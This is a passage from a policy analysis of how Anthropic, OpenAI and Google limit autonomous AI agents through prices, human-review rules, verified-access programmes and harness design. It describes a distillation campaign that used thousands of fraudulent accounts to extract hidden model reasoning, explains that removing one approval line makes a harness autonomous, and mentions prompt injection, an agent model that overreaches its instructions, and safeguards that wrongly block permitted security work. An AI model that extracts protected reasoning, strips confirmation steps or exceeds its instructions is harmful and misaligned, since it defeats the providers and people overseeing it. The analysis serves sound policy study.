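Whether higher prices reduce autonomous use more than human-paced use depends partly on how much of the lost autonomous use is recovered. Suppose, hypothetically, that subscribers run 1,000 autonomous tasks and 1,000 human-paced ones, and that 500 of the autonomous tasks and 200 of the human-paced ones go through outside software. Higher prices end 60% of that outside use, which removes 300 autonomous tasks (g = 0.30) and 120 human-paced ones (a = 0.12, if none of the human-paced users come back). If half of the lost autonomous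 use is recovered, the net shift is 0.15 − 0.12 = +0.03, so autonomous use falls more. If 70% is recovered, the net shift is 0.09 − 0.12 = −0.03, so human-paced use falls more.

Both kinds of user can adapt easily. The developer in Zed can open a terminal, which would bring *a* close to zero and make the restriction look better. But someone whose OpenClaw agent sorted their email every morning can set up a scheduled task in Cowork, on the same plan and at no extra charge. Anthropic would then have moved that autonomous use into its own product, where it could monitor the work more easily, without reducing it or shifting use towards assistance.

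Prices mainly exclude people who pay for agents themselves, such as hobbyists and independent developers, who usually can't charge a $44.60 task to anyone else. Pro subscribers are also at a disadvantage with the strongest models. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable models on your plan*, Max and Ultra include some use of Fable, but Pro subscribers pay for it by the token. This doesn't favour human-paced use either, because a Pro subscriber pays even to ask Fable a single question.

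Most of these prices would barely affect the company that books travel for 300 employees. At the earlier estimate of $1.60 per ticket for an agent that works from screenshots, 300 bookings cost $480 a week before caching. That may be close to what the company would pay a clerk for 15 hours of booking, so a higher price could make it reconsider using the agent. But the company could also write two functions and reduce the cost to about $3 a week. The price would then have changed how the agent works without making the bookings any less autonomous.

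Ansari points out that customers can also get more out of a model by paying to sample it repeatedly or let it reason for longer, sometimes at a cost comparable to a small training run. The customers best able to afford long unattended runs can therefore also afford more capable agents. A higher price stops the tasks that are worth least to the people running them, such as a hobbyist's experiment, but a fraudster who expects to make $10,000 from an overnight run would still pay $44.60.

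Any deterrent effect of price also weakens as models get cheaper. Anthropic says Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, costs 40% less to run than Opus 5, which came out two months earlier. To keep autonomous use equally expensive, Anthropic would have had to add a surcharge to offset the lower cost, and customers would have compared the resulting price with other providers' prices.

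## Which automated uses are forbidden or reserved for approved customers?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google forbid some uses to all customers, whatever they pay, and allow others only if a person reviews the result. Anthropic and OpenAI also reserve some of their strongest functions, mainly in computer security, for customers they have approved.

### Limits on autonomy and bans on harm

A rule limits autonomy if human review would make the same act acceptable. For example, providers forbid an agent from rejecting mortgage applications by itself, but a lender may issue the same rejection once a qualified person has checked it. This rule moves work from autonomous use to assistance. The ban on phishing emails does not, because an agent that sends them would break the rules even if a person read every email first.

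Anthropic, OpenAI and Google set these rules in their usage policies and service terms. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* covers everyone who sends input to Claude, including through a cloud platform or another company's product. The current version took effect on 12 November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Set Different Rules for AI Model Access* (2026). OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) took effect eight days later, and its *Service terms* (2026) add a section on agents. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) is older and shorter. Google's clause on agents is in its *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026).

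| Use | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | What makes it acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents in general | Allowed; the customer answers for their actions | Allowed; the user must provide suitable oversight | Allowed; customers may not automatically bypass requests for confirmation | Depends on the task |
| High-stakes decisions about people | A qualified person must review them, with some exceptions | No automation without human review | No decisions that materially harm a person's rights without human supervision | A human reviewer |
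| Surveillance | No tracking of people without consent | No monitoring or profiling from private information without authorisation | No tracking of people without consent | Consent |
| Mass messaging | No spam, and no automated messages to voters at scale that hide their origin | No spam or political campaigning | No spam or phishing | Disclosure, for messages to voters |
| Breaking into systems | No access without the owner's authorisation | No breach of another's system | No malware or disruption of services | The owner's authorisation, where the company allows for it |

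Most of these rules forbid a harmful act whether a person or an agent performs it. For example, Anthropic's surveillance rule forbids tracking an ex-partner, either by pasting their posts into a chat window or by using an unattended agent.

Anthropic's guidance on agents also spells out harmful acts and does not restrict unattended work, even though its stated concern was agents. *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy* (2026) lists examples such as click farming, flooding a crisis helpline and logging in to another person's account without permission, all of which a person could do by hand, though more slowly. Anthropic first published the guidance in August 2025, together with a new section on computer intrusion. Its *Usage policy update* (2025) attributes the changes to the risk that agents would make cyberattacks and large-scale abuse easier.

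Some rules mention automation without limiting autonomy. Anthropic forbids automated calls to voters at scale if they conceal their artificial origin, so a campaign could comply by disclosing that origin, even if no person monitors the calls. Anthropic does limit automation itself in one small case, by forbidding customers to automate account creation on its platform.

### Who has to review a high-stakes decision

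Anthropic sets the most detailed requirement for human review. It names 11 areas, including credit, insurance, hiring and medical treatment. When Claude recommends an outcome in one of them, a qualified person must review the recommendation before the customer acts on it or passes it on as advice. The reviewer needs relevant training or experience, a licence if the law requires one, and the authority to change the result. The customer must also tell the person affected that it used AI.

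Where the law allows, customers can skip the review for certain decisions that wholly favour the individual, such as paying an insurance claim or continuing a public benefit. Paying part of a claim doesn't qualify. If an insurer's AI agent handled 10,000 claims a month and recommended paying 7,000 in full, the insurer could let it pay those without review. Reviewing the other 3,000 at five minutes each would take 250 hours of staff time a month, the work of fewer than two full-time employees.

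OpenAI's rule is broader and vaguer. The company forbids "automation of high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without human review" and names 12 areas as examples. The rule doesn't exempt favourable decisions, so the same insurer might have to review all 10,000 claims, which would take more than 800 hours. But OpenAI doesn't say how qualified the reviewer must be or how thorough the review must be.

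OpenAI's rule covers transactions and submissions as well as decisions. Anthropic's marketing describes an agent that files claims through an insurer's website. Anthropic's review requirement probably doesn't apply to that agent, because filing a claim doesn't determine its outcome. OpenAI's rule would require human review if the submission materially affected someone's insurance.

Google asks only for "human supervision", and only where an automated decision materially harms someone's rights. In Feng and colleagues' terms for the user's role, Anthropic requires an approver, while Google might accept an observer who can step in. But for medicine, Google's API terms are the strictest of the three. They forbid customers to use the service in clinical practice or to provide medical advice. The ban applies equally to a doctor who wants to check a treatment plan line by line and a clinic that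 wants to automate its appointments with patients, so it doesn't favour assistance over automation.

Anthropic lets a machine that could injure someone act on Claude's output without human approval if a qualified person can watch it and stop it at any time. The machine must also stop or hold a safe state if it loses its connection to Anthropic. Limits on speed, force or temperature must come from the equipment or a separate controller, because a model that gets the task wrong could also get the limit wrong.

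Anthropic's current policy covers more business uses than the previous one. In 2025, Anthropic said its high-risk requirements applied only when consumers saw the model's output, not to dealings between businesses. They now apply to anyone who uses Claude for a high-risk recommendation, including an employer that ranks job applicants or sets workers' shifts. Anthropic still exempts internal research and drafting that don't produce the recommendation itself.

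### Does a review requirement pass the net-shift test?

If customers make 10,000 high-stakes decisions autonomously and 10,000 with a person's review, and the rule applies to 3,000 of the autonomous ones, full compliance moves those 3,000 to human review. Reviewed use rises by 30% (g = 0.3) and autonomous use falls by 30% (a = −0.3), for a net shift of +0.6. If customers ignore the rule for 80% of the affected decisions, each change is only 6% and the net shift is +0.12. The shift stays positive as long as some customers comply and the extra burden doesn't make others give up assistance.

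Compliance with human-review requirements is hard to verify. API traffic doesn't show whether a loan officer checks Claude's assessment, so the provider normally learns that nobody is reviewing decisions only if someone complains. Anthropic's disclosure rule helps a little, because an applicant who knows that the lender used AI can ask who checked the decision. OpenAI's and Google's usage policies have no general disclosure requirement like this.

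A customer can also have a person approve each recommendation without properly reviewing it. If the hypothetical insurer allows ten seconds for each of its 3,000 monthly reviews, the work takes about eight hours a month. Anthropic requires the person to review each recommendation "meaningfully", but a provider would have to inspect the insurer's records to find out whether the person did.

### Confirmation requests and other duties for agents

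Google has the clearest rule against autonomy itself, whatever the task. Customers of its agentic services, including computer use, must accept this condition: "You will not automatically bypass any requests for human confirmation." If the travel app ran on Google's computer-use service and automatically answered "yes" to every confirmation request, it would break the terms even if each purchase were harmless.

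The clause contractually requires developers to respect confirmation requests, whether Google trains its model to make them or builds them into the service. Google can therefore tighten the limit by making its model request confirmation more often, without changing the contract. But the rule doesn't require the model to request confirmation, and a user who taps "yes" without reading hasn't bypassed anything automatically. Developers can also avoid confirmation requests within the terms by writing their own functions.

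OpenAI leaves more to users. Its service terms make them responsible for what its agentic features do on their behalf, and for oversight "appropriate to the task and its potential consequences". For purchases, users must give suitable guidance, monitor their accounts and report errors promptly. Someone can meet those duties by setting a budget beforehand and checking the bank statement afterwards, so the terms mainly determine who bears the loss when an unattended agent makes a wrong purchase.

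Google also limits automated use of its search results, probably to protect its search business, though its terms don't describe the limits as a safety measure. An application that connects Gemini to Google Search may display the results only to the end user who submitted the prompt, and customers may not use automated tools to collect the links, for example to build an index.

### OpenAI's approval rule for intermediaries

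Some companies resell access to other companies' models and add little. A model router, for example, gives its customers one API and forwards each request to whichever model suits it. The provider sees all of those requests as coming from one account.

Since 20 November 2026, OpenAI has required operators to get its review and approval before offering services that let others use its models directly. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Adds Review and Approval Before Direct Model Access* (2026) reports that OpenAI names model routers and AI gateways as examples. Approved operators must apply safeguards that meet OpenAI's standards, investigate suspected misuse and keep enforcement consistent across their services. OpenAI can then hold the operator responsible and ask it to remove one abusive user instead of cutting off the whole service and all its customers.

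OpenAI doesn't require approval solely because an application uses its models to power its own features, so the travel app is exempt, though it must still follow every other rule. A writing tool with a fixed button for correcting grammar is also clearly an application, but a coding tool is harder to classify if it lets users choose a model from a menu and send it almost anything. The word "solely" suggests that a product with its own features could still need approval if it also gave users direct access, but OpenAI hasn't published a more exact test.

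The rule doesn't distinguish autonomous use from assistance. A router needs approval even if all its customers are people using a chat window, but the company that automatically books travel for 300 employees, with no one supervising, doesn't. Most agents reach users through an application, so the exemption probably covers a large share of autonomous use.

OpenAI once reviewed applications individually, which could have allowed it to draw the distinction. The changelog in its usage policies shows that in 2021 it set requirements case by case and did not permit generators of tweets or Instagram posts. In October 2022 it stopped making developers wait for approval after they submitted an application, and two weeks later it stopped requiring them to register applications and relied instead on automated and manual monitoring. A review before launch could reveal whether a product has a confirmation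 button, but reviewing every customer's product would be as hard as inspecting builders' code.

Anthropic bans unauthorised resale, including resale through consumer subscriptions. Its November update also clarified that a company can't use Claude if people or organisations in an unsupported region control the company or own most of it, even if it is based elsewhere.

### Functions for approved customers

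Anthropic permits security research on a system if the customer owns it, has the owner's authorisation, or is working within a programme that invites people to report flaws. Even then, Anthropic's real-time safeguards can block Claude's output. Anthropic says that a block doesn't by itself mean the customer broke a rule, which implies that the safeguards stop some permitted work. Customers who do security research can apply to the Cyber Verification Program for adjusted safeguards. Anthropic has a similar programme for the life sciences, with separate eligibility criteria.

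OpenAI has a similar trusted-access program for cyber work. It limited GPT-6 Astra's full cyber functions to a small group, and the version other customers received refuses advanced cyber requests. OpenAI can also grant exceptions to its usage policies after considering the partner, the proposed use, the safeguards and the partner's commitments. Each exception covers only that partner and that use.

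The US government has also taken part in selecting which customers get access. In June 2026, OpenAI staggered the release of its newest model, GPT-5.6, at the Trump administration's request, and customers needed government clearance to get it (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*). The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT 5.6 rollout now requires US government approval* linked the request to an executive order that called for voluntary reviews of new models, particularly for cybersecurity. The restriction applied to the whole model, so it also delayed customers who wanted it for ordinary tasks such as spreadsheet work.

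| Restricted access | What a customer needs | What others get |
|---|---|---|
| Claude with adjusted cyber safeguards | Acceptance into the Cyber Verification Program | Permission for authorised research, but safeguards that may block it |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | A place in one of Anthropic's verification programmes | Anthropic's other models |
| GPT-6 Astra's full cyber functions | Selection by OpenAI | A version that refuses advanced cyber requests |
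| GPT-5.6 at its first release | Clearance by the US government | No access until the wider release |
| OpenAI's models for police or intelligence work | OpenAI's review and approval | No permission for that use |

None of these conditions depends on how closely a person supervises the model. A verified security company may be able to run Claude overnight against its own network, while an unverified student may be blocked from the same work even if they read every line.

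### The limits on AI development in Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, Anthropic restricted Claude Fable 5 by subject rather than mainly through a scheme for approved users. It limited the model's help with developing the most advanced AI systems and estimated that this would affect 0.03% of traffic. At first Anthropic did not tell users when the limits took effect, but it then switched to visible blocking.

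The restriction affects an average of three requests in 10,000, and it would affect none from the travel app. The affected requests come mostly from people who build or study AI systems, some of whom could meet the limit many times a day. The share of all traffic is therefore a poor measure of how much the restriction burdens the group it targets.

The change from hidden limits to visible blocks matters most to that group. A researcher who gets a poor answer from a model will normally assume the idea was bad or the question was unclear. If the provider deliberately weakened the answer, the researcher may abandon a good idea or publish a false result about what the model can do. In an agent loop the damage could spread, because later steps build on the weakened answer. After a visible block, the harness can stop, try another model or call in a person.

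Visible blocking was the better choice, even if it makes evasion somewhat easier. Hiding the limits would make it harder for people to learn which wordings fail and keep trying until one works. But it would also prevent other customers from knowing when a limit applies, so they couldn't report mistaken ones. Losing those reports is a serious drawback when a restriction rests on an uncertain judgement about the subject of a request.

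### Enforcement against many small accounts

Google, Anthropic and OpenAI all combine automated checks with some form of investigation. Google uses automated systems and human review to find misuse, according to its *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*. Anthropic and OpenAI can cut off an account, though Anthropic may start with a warning and OpenAI allows appeals. These penalties work best against customers with something to lose, such as a company whose product depends on its account.

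A campaign in July 2026 shows how little they deter someone with a large supply of accounts. Its operators were trying to extract OpenAI's protected reasoning, the record a model produces while working through a task, which is hidden from users. Another developer could use this record to train a competing model, a practice called adversarial distillation. The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities* reports that the activity began at a low level on 1 July. On 24 and 25 July, OpenAI saw 16,000 matching requests from more than 4,000 users. It later found related activity across more than 15,000 users and stopped all of it by 28 July.

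That is fewer than four matching requests per user over two days. The train booking at the start took three, so by volume these accounts would have looked like travellers buying a ticket. A quota low enough to stop them would also have blocked nearly every agent and most people who asked a follow-up question. OpenAI could find the campaign only by recognising the content of the requests and the links between accounts.

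Anthropic reported a similar pattern, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*. The company said that Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, had relayed almost 300,000 customer requests to Anthropic in ten days through 5,380 fraudulent accounts. That averages fewer than six requests per account per day.

The evidence about who ran the campaign against OpenAI is weaker than the evidence that it happened. OpenAI attributed a core group of the activity to people associated with Moonshot, but said it didn't know whether all the operators were working for one actor. Johnson (2026) noted in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that the company offered no hard evidence for the attribution. In July, Moonshot had denied using distillation to create its Kimi K3 model. OpenAI also didn't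 publish how many of the 16,000 attempts succeeded.

OpenAI banned or restricted accounts, tightened sign-up controls and worked with outside services that had carried some of the traffic. Infobae's *OpenAI endurece sus reglas para impedir que rivales entrenen modelos* (2026) links the campaign to the policy changes OpenAI announced in October, including stricter rules on training other models and the approval rule for intermediaries. The link is plausible because an approved intermediary would have to investigate such accounts itself, but stricter terms won't deter an operator willing to open thousands of fraudulent accounts.

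Changes to the models and the API seem to have helped more. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* reports a test in which automated attackers tried to recover protected reasoning. They succeeded in 54.0% of attempts against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra with the new ones. OpenAI designed and ran the test itself, and new kinds of attack may do better. Still, a safeguard that blocks the method works against all of a customer's 15,000 accounts, whereas suspending 14,000 of them would leave 1,000 working.

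Independent researchers contributed to the defence by reporting related weaknesses to OpenAI, which confirmed them. Yet OpenAI's usage policies forbid "unsolicited safety testing", and Anthropic requires prior authorisation for attempts to bypass its safeguards. These rules let a provider suspend an attacker who claims to be a researcher, but they also leave honest researchers dependent on the provider's goodwill.

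### Wrongful blocks

Computer security is hard to police because attackers and defenders do much of the same work. Users have reported that OpenAI's safeguards wrongly blocked reverse engineering, which means taking a finished program apart to learn how it works. Analysts do this to stop malware, while attackers do it to find a way into commercial software. If both paste in code and ask what it does, the text may give a classifier no way to distinguish them.

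A stricter or looser threshold can't solve this, since it would treat the two requests alike. Verification can help because the provider learns who is asking and what work they do, which the request alone doesn't show. The provider then answers the approved analyst and refuses the anonymous attacker. It also refuses analysts who haven't applied or whose applications it rejected.

### Selecting by user and subject, or by autonomy?

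Restrictions by user and subject can reduce harm while blocking much less legitimate work than a general restriction on autonomy. In a hypothetical example, a provider's customers run 10,000 autonomous tasks and 10,000 human-paced ones. Of these, 100 of each kind involve advanced cyber work, and 20 of those 200 are attacks, 15 of them autonomous. Verified customers run 90 of the 200, including two attacks by a customer who deceived the provider. A ban on autonomous tasks would block 10,000 tasks to stop 15 attacks. If the provider instead allowed only verified customers to do advanced cyber work, it would block 110 tasks and stop 18 attacks.

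If the provider blocks advanced cyber work for everyone else, it stops 18 attacks and 92 legitimate tasks, or about five legitimate tasks for each attack. If it instead blocks 60% of all autonomous tasks, regardless of subject, it stops about nine attacks and 5,991 legitimate tasks, or 666 for each attack. The first rule still works fairly well if the classifier is imperfect. Wrongly blocking 1% of the 19,800 unrelated tasks would stop another 198 legitimate ones, raising the ratio to about 16 legitimate tasks for each attack.

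However, the first rule achieves nothing by the net-shift test. If half of the 110 blocked tasks are autonomous and half are human-paced, both kinds of use fall by 0.55%. This rule suits a provider that wants fewer cyberattacks, but one that wants to slow the world's move towards autonomous agents would need a different measure. The policies suggest that Anthropic and OpenAI mostly want fewer cyberattacks, with high-stakes decisions as the main exception.

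Vetting customers also addresses only the dangers that come from the customers themselves, such as fraud. It doesn't stop an agent from exceeding its instructions, and a model with GPT-6.1 Astra's tendency to overreach could do so for a bank or hospital with excellent credentials. Nor does it stop prompt injection, in which an attacker uses an honest customer's access. A confirmation step could prevent harm in both cases.

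Approval requirements most hurt legitimate users who have little claim to a provider's attention. A large security company can supply references and sign written terms, but a student, a volunteer who maintains open-source software or a small company in an unsupported region may do equally useful work and have no way to qualify. Verification also requires people to hand over personal or business information, and it lets a few companies, and sometimes a government, influence who may use the best tools to defend a network.

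A provider could combine the two approaches by giving approved customers the full cyber functions only in a harness that asks for confirmation before each action against a live system. This would guard against both dishonest users and overreaching agents, but it would slow down defenders, who may need to respond to an automated attack faster than a person can read the confirmation requests.

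## Can customers rebuild a withheld feature themselves?

Requiring a harness that requests confirmation before each risky action does little good if customers can replace it with one that doesn't. Some features are easier to rebuild than others. If a provider sold only an API that takes text and images and returns text, a competent software team could build a tool loop in an afternoon and background execution in a few weeks. Computer use also requires a model that can find a button in a screenshot, an ability the team couldn't add by writing code.

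### A loop in ten lines

This pseudocode would run the travel app's agent:

```
record = instructions + tool descriptions + traveller's message
repeat at most 50 times:
    output = model(record)
    add output to record
    if output contains no tool call:
        show output to the traveller and stop
    for each tool call in output:
        result = run(tool call)
        add result to record
alert a member of staff
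```

A commercial version also has to handle errors, cap spending and shorten the record, but builders can get these features from free harnesses. One of them, mini-SWE-agent, is about 200 lines long and gives the model a single tool, a command line. A builder can require approval by adding one line before `run` that waits for a person, and can make the agent autonomous again by deleting it. If the provider withdraws function calling, the builder can use the plain-text method described earlier in the train ticket example.

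Loops like this are older than the providers' agent products. In 2022, Yao and colleagues published ReAct, a method in which a model alternates between written reasoning and actions such as searching Wikipedia. They taught a general language model the pattern with a few examples in the prompt. Auto-GPT, an open-source program released in March 2023, ran OpenAI's GPT-4 in a loop and had it choose its own subtasks. OpenAI didn't add function calling to its API until that June, so Auto-GPT's prompt told the model to write commands as formatted text. Users had to approve each command unless they turned on continuous mode.

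Auto-GPT attracted a lot of attention but worked badly, often repeating itself or losing track of its goal. Its loop had much the same structure as those of agents that now complete long coding tasks, which suggests that most of the improvement came from the models.

### Keeping a task alive overnight

For background execution, the builder needs a database and a server that stays on. When a traveller submits a job, the app saves it in the database, and a separate program called a worker picks it up and runs the loop. The worker saves the record after every round. If the server crashes, another worker loads the record and carries on.

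The hardest part is handling actions that can't safely happen twice. If the server crashes after buying the £64 ticket but before saving the result, the next worker might buy another. To prevent this, the builder can give each purchase a unique reference before sending it and have the payment system reject any repeat. Software companies have long used this method for ordinary payments, and it doesn't depend on the model.

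Without OpenAI's background mode, the builder would also have to resend any request whose connection dropped. In the earlier 100-step example, the last request contains 208,000 tokens, so resending it would cost about 83 cents at Opus 5.5's price, or 8 cents if the text were still cached. Withdrawing background mode would therefore make overnight bookings slightly more expensive but wouldn't prevent them. A strict time limit on every response would be harder to get around, but it would also cut off people waiting for answers to difficult questions.

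### Finding the right place to click

Most of the software for computer use is also easy to supply. Willison started Anthropic's 2024 demonstration with one command, which set up a Linux desktop in an isolated container. The demonstration code took screenshots and passed the model's clicks to an existing program that moves the mouse. Anthropic published the instructions it gave the model for using the tool. But a customer could not have supplied the model's ability to return accurate coordinates. Willison noted that earlier Anthropic and OpenAI models lacked this ability.

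SeeAct, a web agent that Zheng and colleagues presented in January 2024, chose each action and located its target on the page in separate steps. It used GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that could read images, to describe the next action on a live website. When a person translated each description into the right click or keystroke, the system completed 51.1% of tasks. The best automatic method, which combined the screenshot with the page's HTML (the code that lists its buttons and fields), did substantially worse because GPT-4V often described the right action but couldn't reliably identify where to perform it.

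On websites, customers can partly avoid the problem by giving the model a numbered list of the page's buttons. OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025) reports that the model behind Operator, which worked from the screen alone, completed 87.0% of tasks on WebVoyager, a test on live sites such as Amazon. The previous best screen-based system had managed 56.0%, but agents built specifically for browsing had already reached 87.0%. On WebArena, which uses copies of shops and forums, Operator's model scored 58.1%, compared with 36.2% for the previous best screen-based system and 57.1% for the browsing agents. Browser Use, an open-source harness, reported about 89% on WebVoyager in late 2024 with GPT-4o, which OpenAI also used as the base for Operator's model. Its developers graded their own results on a reduced set of tasks, so the two-point lead means little. Still, a free harness and a general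 model seem to have come close to a specially trained one on simple web tasks.

Desktop software is harder because many programs don't provide a usable list of what is on the screen. OSWorld tests models on tasks in full operating systems, and people complete about 72% of them. In October 2024, Anthropic reported 14.9% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with 7.7% for the next-best model that worked from screenshots. Three months later, OpenAI reported 38.1%, up from a previous best of 22.0%.

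These gaps are consistent with a large benefit from training, but they don't measure it, because each comparison is between different models that also differ in general ability. Even comparing the October version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with its predecessor would mix several changes, since its coding score also rose, from 33.4% to 49.0% on a standard test. Scores also depend on the number of steps a model is allowed. Claude scored 22.0% on OSWorld when it had more steps, according to Anthropic's launch announcement, and OpenAI found that its model's score rose with the step limit. Customers can raise that limit without the provider's help.

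OpenAI's smaller trials give a better idea of what training contributed. Its model created a playlist or a shopping list in ten out of ten attempts, but succeeded in only four out of ten with an unfamiliar text editor. OpenAI attributes such failures to interfaces that rarely appeared in the model's training. Customers could compensate for some weaknesses with better instructions. On a venue-hire site, hints about which filters to use raised the success rate from three in ten to eight in ten.

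Scores in late 2026 come mostly from OSWorld 2.0, a newer test that gives partial credit. OpenAI reports 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra and 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Steel.dev, which tracks published results, lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 77.9%, though that model fully completed only 41.7% of the tasks. Anthropic modified the tasks and grading, while OpenAI used a subset that works offline, so their figures don't establish which model is better. Neither company's figures can be compared with the 14.9% from 2024.

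Simular, which builds its own computer-use agent, reports 73.0% on the same test at $15.70 per task. So an outside company may be able to match the providers' results, but Simular co-wrote the benchmark and reported its own score. Its agent fully completed 28.25% of tasks, well below Fable 5.1's rate. Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026) lists GPT-5.5 at 46.7% with a tool that carries out several actions at once and Claude Opus 4.7 at 20.3% with the standard tool. Because the tools differed, those scores don't show how much of the gap came from the model.

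### Memory and the ARC-AGI-3 results

The results so far suggest that training matters more than packaging. The best evidence against this comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games whose rules the player has to discover. Systems score higher for solving more levels and for using fewer actions relative to people.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for one model in two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, using features of OpenAI's API.

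| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% for $26,098 | 98.6% for $17,332 |
| High | 54.8% for $40,705 | 99.9% for $18,817 |
| None | 35.2% for $49,791 | 96.7% for $23,457 |

The best scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, came from different effort settings. The provider's context management added 36 points at maximum effort and 45 at high effort. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* also warns against comparing Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, because Sol's score came from the Standard harness.

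OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* had already explained the effect in July 2026. The official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. Preserving the reasoning and condensing old messages raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut its output tokens to about a sixth.

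A customer can't fully reproduce the first setting because OpenAI keeps the reasoning hidden. The customer can only pass it back to OpenAI's API, and only while OpenAI allows this. But customers can build another kind of memory. *PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026) had the harness write every observation, action and result to a text file, which the agent then searched with ordinary code. Adding this log raised the same coding agents' scores on the public games by an average of 18.0 points. With Claude Fable 5 and a larger action budget, the method scored 97.4%, counting the better of two runs for each game.

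PRO-LONG's prompt is only about 30 lines long, but most of the tests ran inside Codex or Claude Code, so the researchers relied partly on harnesses that providers had written. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* describes the same approach in an independent open-source kit. It claims a score of 99.95% for Claude Opus 5, whose official score is 30.16%. The gain may be smaller than it looks, because Strands Agents makes the kit and its run covered 25 games, the number in the public set, while ARC Prize bases official scores on unpublished games. It is probably still large.

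Packaging made a large difference on ARC-AGI-3 because the Standard harness provided so little. Adding a working memory, from either the provider or a text file, recovered skills the model already had. If OpenAI withdrew its context management, customers who did nothing would lose a great deal, but those who added a searchable log might lose much less. A log suits these games unusually well because text can record the whole board. Agents that work from screenshots or follow a delicate negotiation would be harder to restore this way.

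### Studies that vary the harness and the model

To find out what a provider's harness is worth, researchers need to run the same model in several harnesses and repeat identical runs. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) ran seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent on real software repairs from the SWE-bench Verified test. The agents had no internet access. In early runs with access, some models fetched the published fix in 71% of attempts.

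Claude Opus 5.5 passed 36 or 37 of the 45 hardest tasks in the Claude Code harness, 37 in mini-SWE-agent and 38 in OpenCode. The weakest of the seven models passed between 10 and 15. In the median comparison, changing the harness altered the outcome of 13% of tasks, the same as rerunning an unchanged agent, while changing the model altered 26%. On 391 easier tasks, Opus 5.5 scored about two points higher in Claude Code than in the other two harnesses, which could be due to chance. It passed more than 93% of those tasks in every harness, so a better harness could not have helped much.

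Anthropic claims that Claude works more reliably with the tools it was trained on. For coding, at least, any such advantage appears small, since Claude did about as well with only a command line. Claude Code also put 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions before every request, compared with 800 for mini-SWE-agent. For Opus 5.5, this made little difference to the total cost, which was 42 cents per task in Claude Code and 39 cents in mini-SWE-agent.

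METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, reached a similar result with longer tasks. It measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR compared Claude Code and Codex with its own general harnesses, one of which is a simple ReAct loop. Opus 4.5 did better in Claude Code than in ReAct in 50.7% of repeated resamples of the results, so neither harness had a clear advantage. GPT-5 did better in Codex than in a METR harness in only 14.5%. GPT-5 in Codex ended many runs by offering to do more, although no user was there to reply. Codex and Claude Code are mostly products for people who check in on the work, so some of their design may not help with unattended tasks.

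*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) argues that on long tasks, the harness often affects performance more than the choice among comparable leading models. On SWE-bench Pro, a harder coding test, six leading models scored within 4.9 points of one another in a standard harness. Claude Opus 4.5 gained 9.5 points when it moved from that harness to Claude Code. On another test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in one harness and 34% in another.

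Most of their leaderboard figures lack the repeated runs that Liu and Han used, but a gap of 34 points is too large to dismiss as noise. Neither harness in that comparison came from the model's provider. A bad harness can make a good model perform poorly, and a customer can avoid that by choosing a better harness. The argument also covers only models of comparable ability. A provider that left agent training out of a model would be selling a weaker one, and the 4.9-point spread among fully trained models doesn't measure how much weaker.

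*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested three harnesses with five models on questions that require web research and files. The largest gap between harnesses for a single model was 28 points, for Claude Opus 4.7 on the harder questions. The gap falls to 14 points if runs that failed because of a software fault count as wrong answers. One harness had a different web tool from the other two, which may explain part of the gap. An outside developer could write any of the three harnesses, so the experiment is better evidence of the skill a customer needs than of the value of a provider's product.

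Comparisons over time suggest that the model affects performance more than the harness does. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) reports that one coding harness rose from 49.0% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 73.2% with Opus 4. Three harnesses running Opus 4 or 4.5 scored between 73.2% and 77.6%, and some of that difference came from mixing the two models. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) compared 66 pairings of model and harness and found that the best harness depended on both the model and the task. It ran each task once, so some of its rankings may be due to chance. A customer who loses a provider's harness should therefore test several replacements on its own work, which takes time and money but no special access.

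### What each kind of withholding would cost

The table gives rough judgements for a competent software team. "Interface" means the provider's ready-made tool or setting.

| Feature | Without the interface | Without the hosting | Without the training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool loop | Low: commands in plain text, with some format errors | Low: a short program | High: the model chooses poor actions or gives up |
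| Background execution | Low: the team's own job queue | Low to moderate: a server, a database and staff to maintain them | High for long tasks, little for short ones |
| Memory in long tasks | Moderate: a searchable log, without the hidden reasoning | Low: storage space | Moderate to high: the model forgets instructions |
| Computer use on websites | Low: page structure and browser software | Low to moderate: isolated browsers | Moderate: simple sites still work |
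| Computer use on desktops | Low: code for screenshots and clicks | Moderate: virtual machines | High: the model misses its targets |

Rebuilding a withheld feature would be much harder for someone who can't program. The hobbyist who sets up a scheduled task in Cowork may not be able to use the pseudocode, so withdrawing hosting could end much casual autonomous use. The company that books travel for 300 employees would have a replacement running within weeks. It would also have to take over security, and a hurried team might give its agent more access than the provider's sandbox did.

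### Could a provider train only for assistance?

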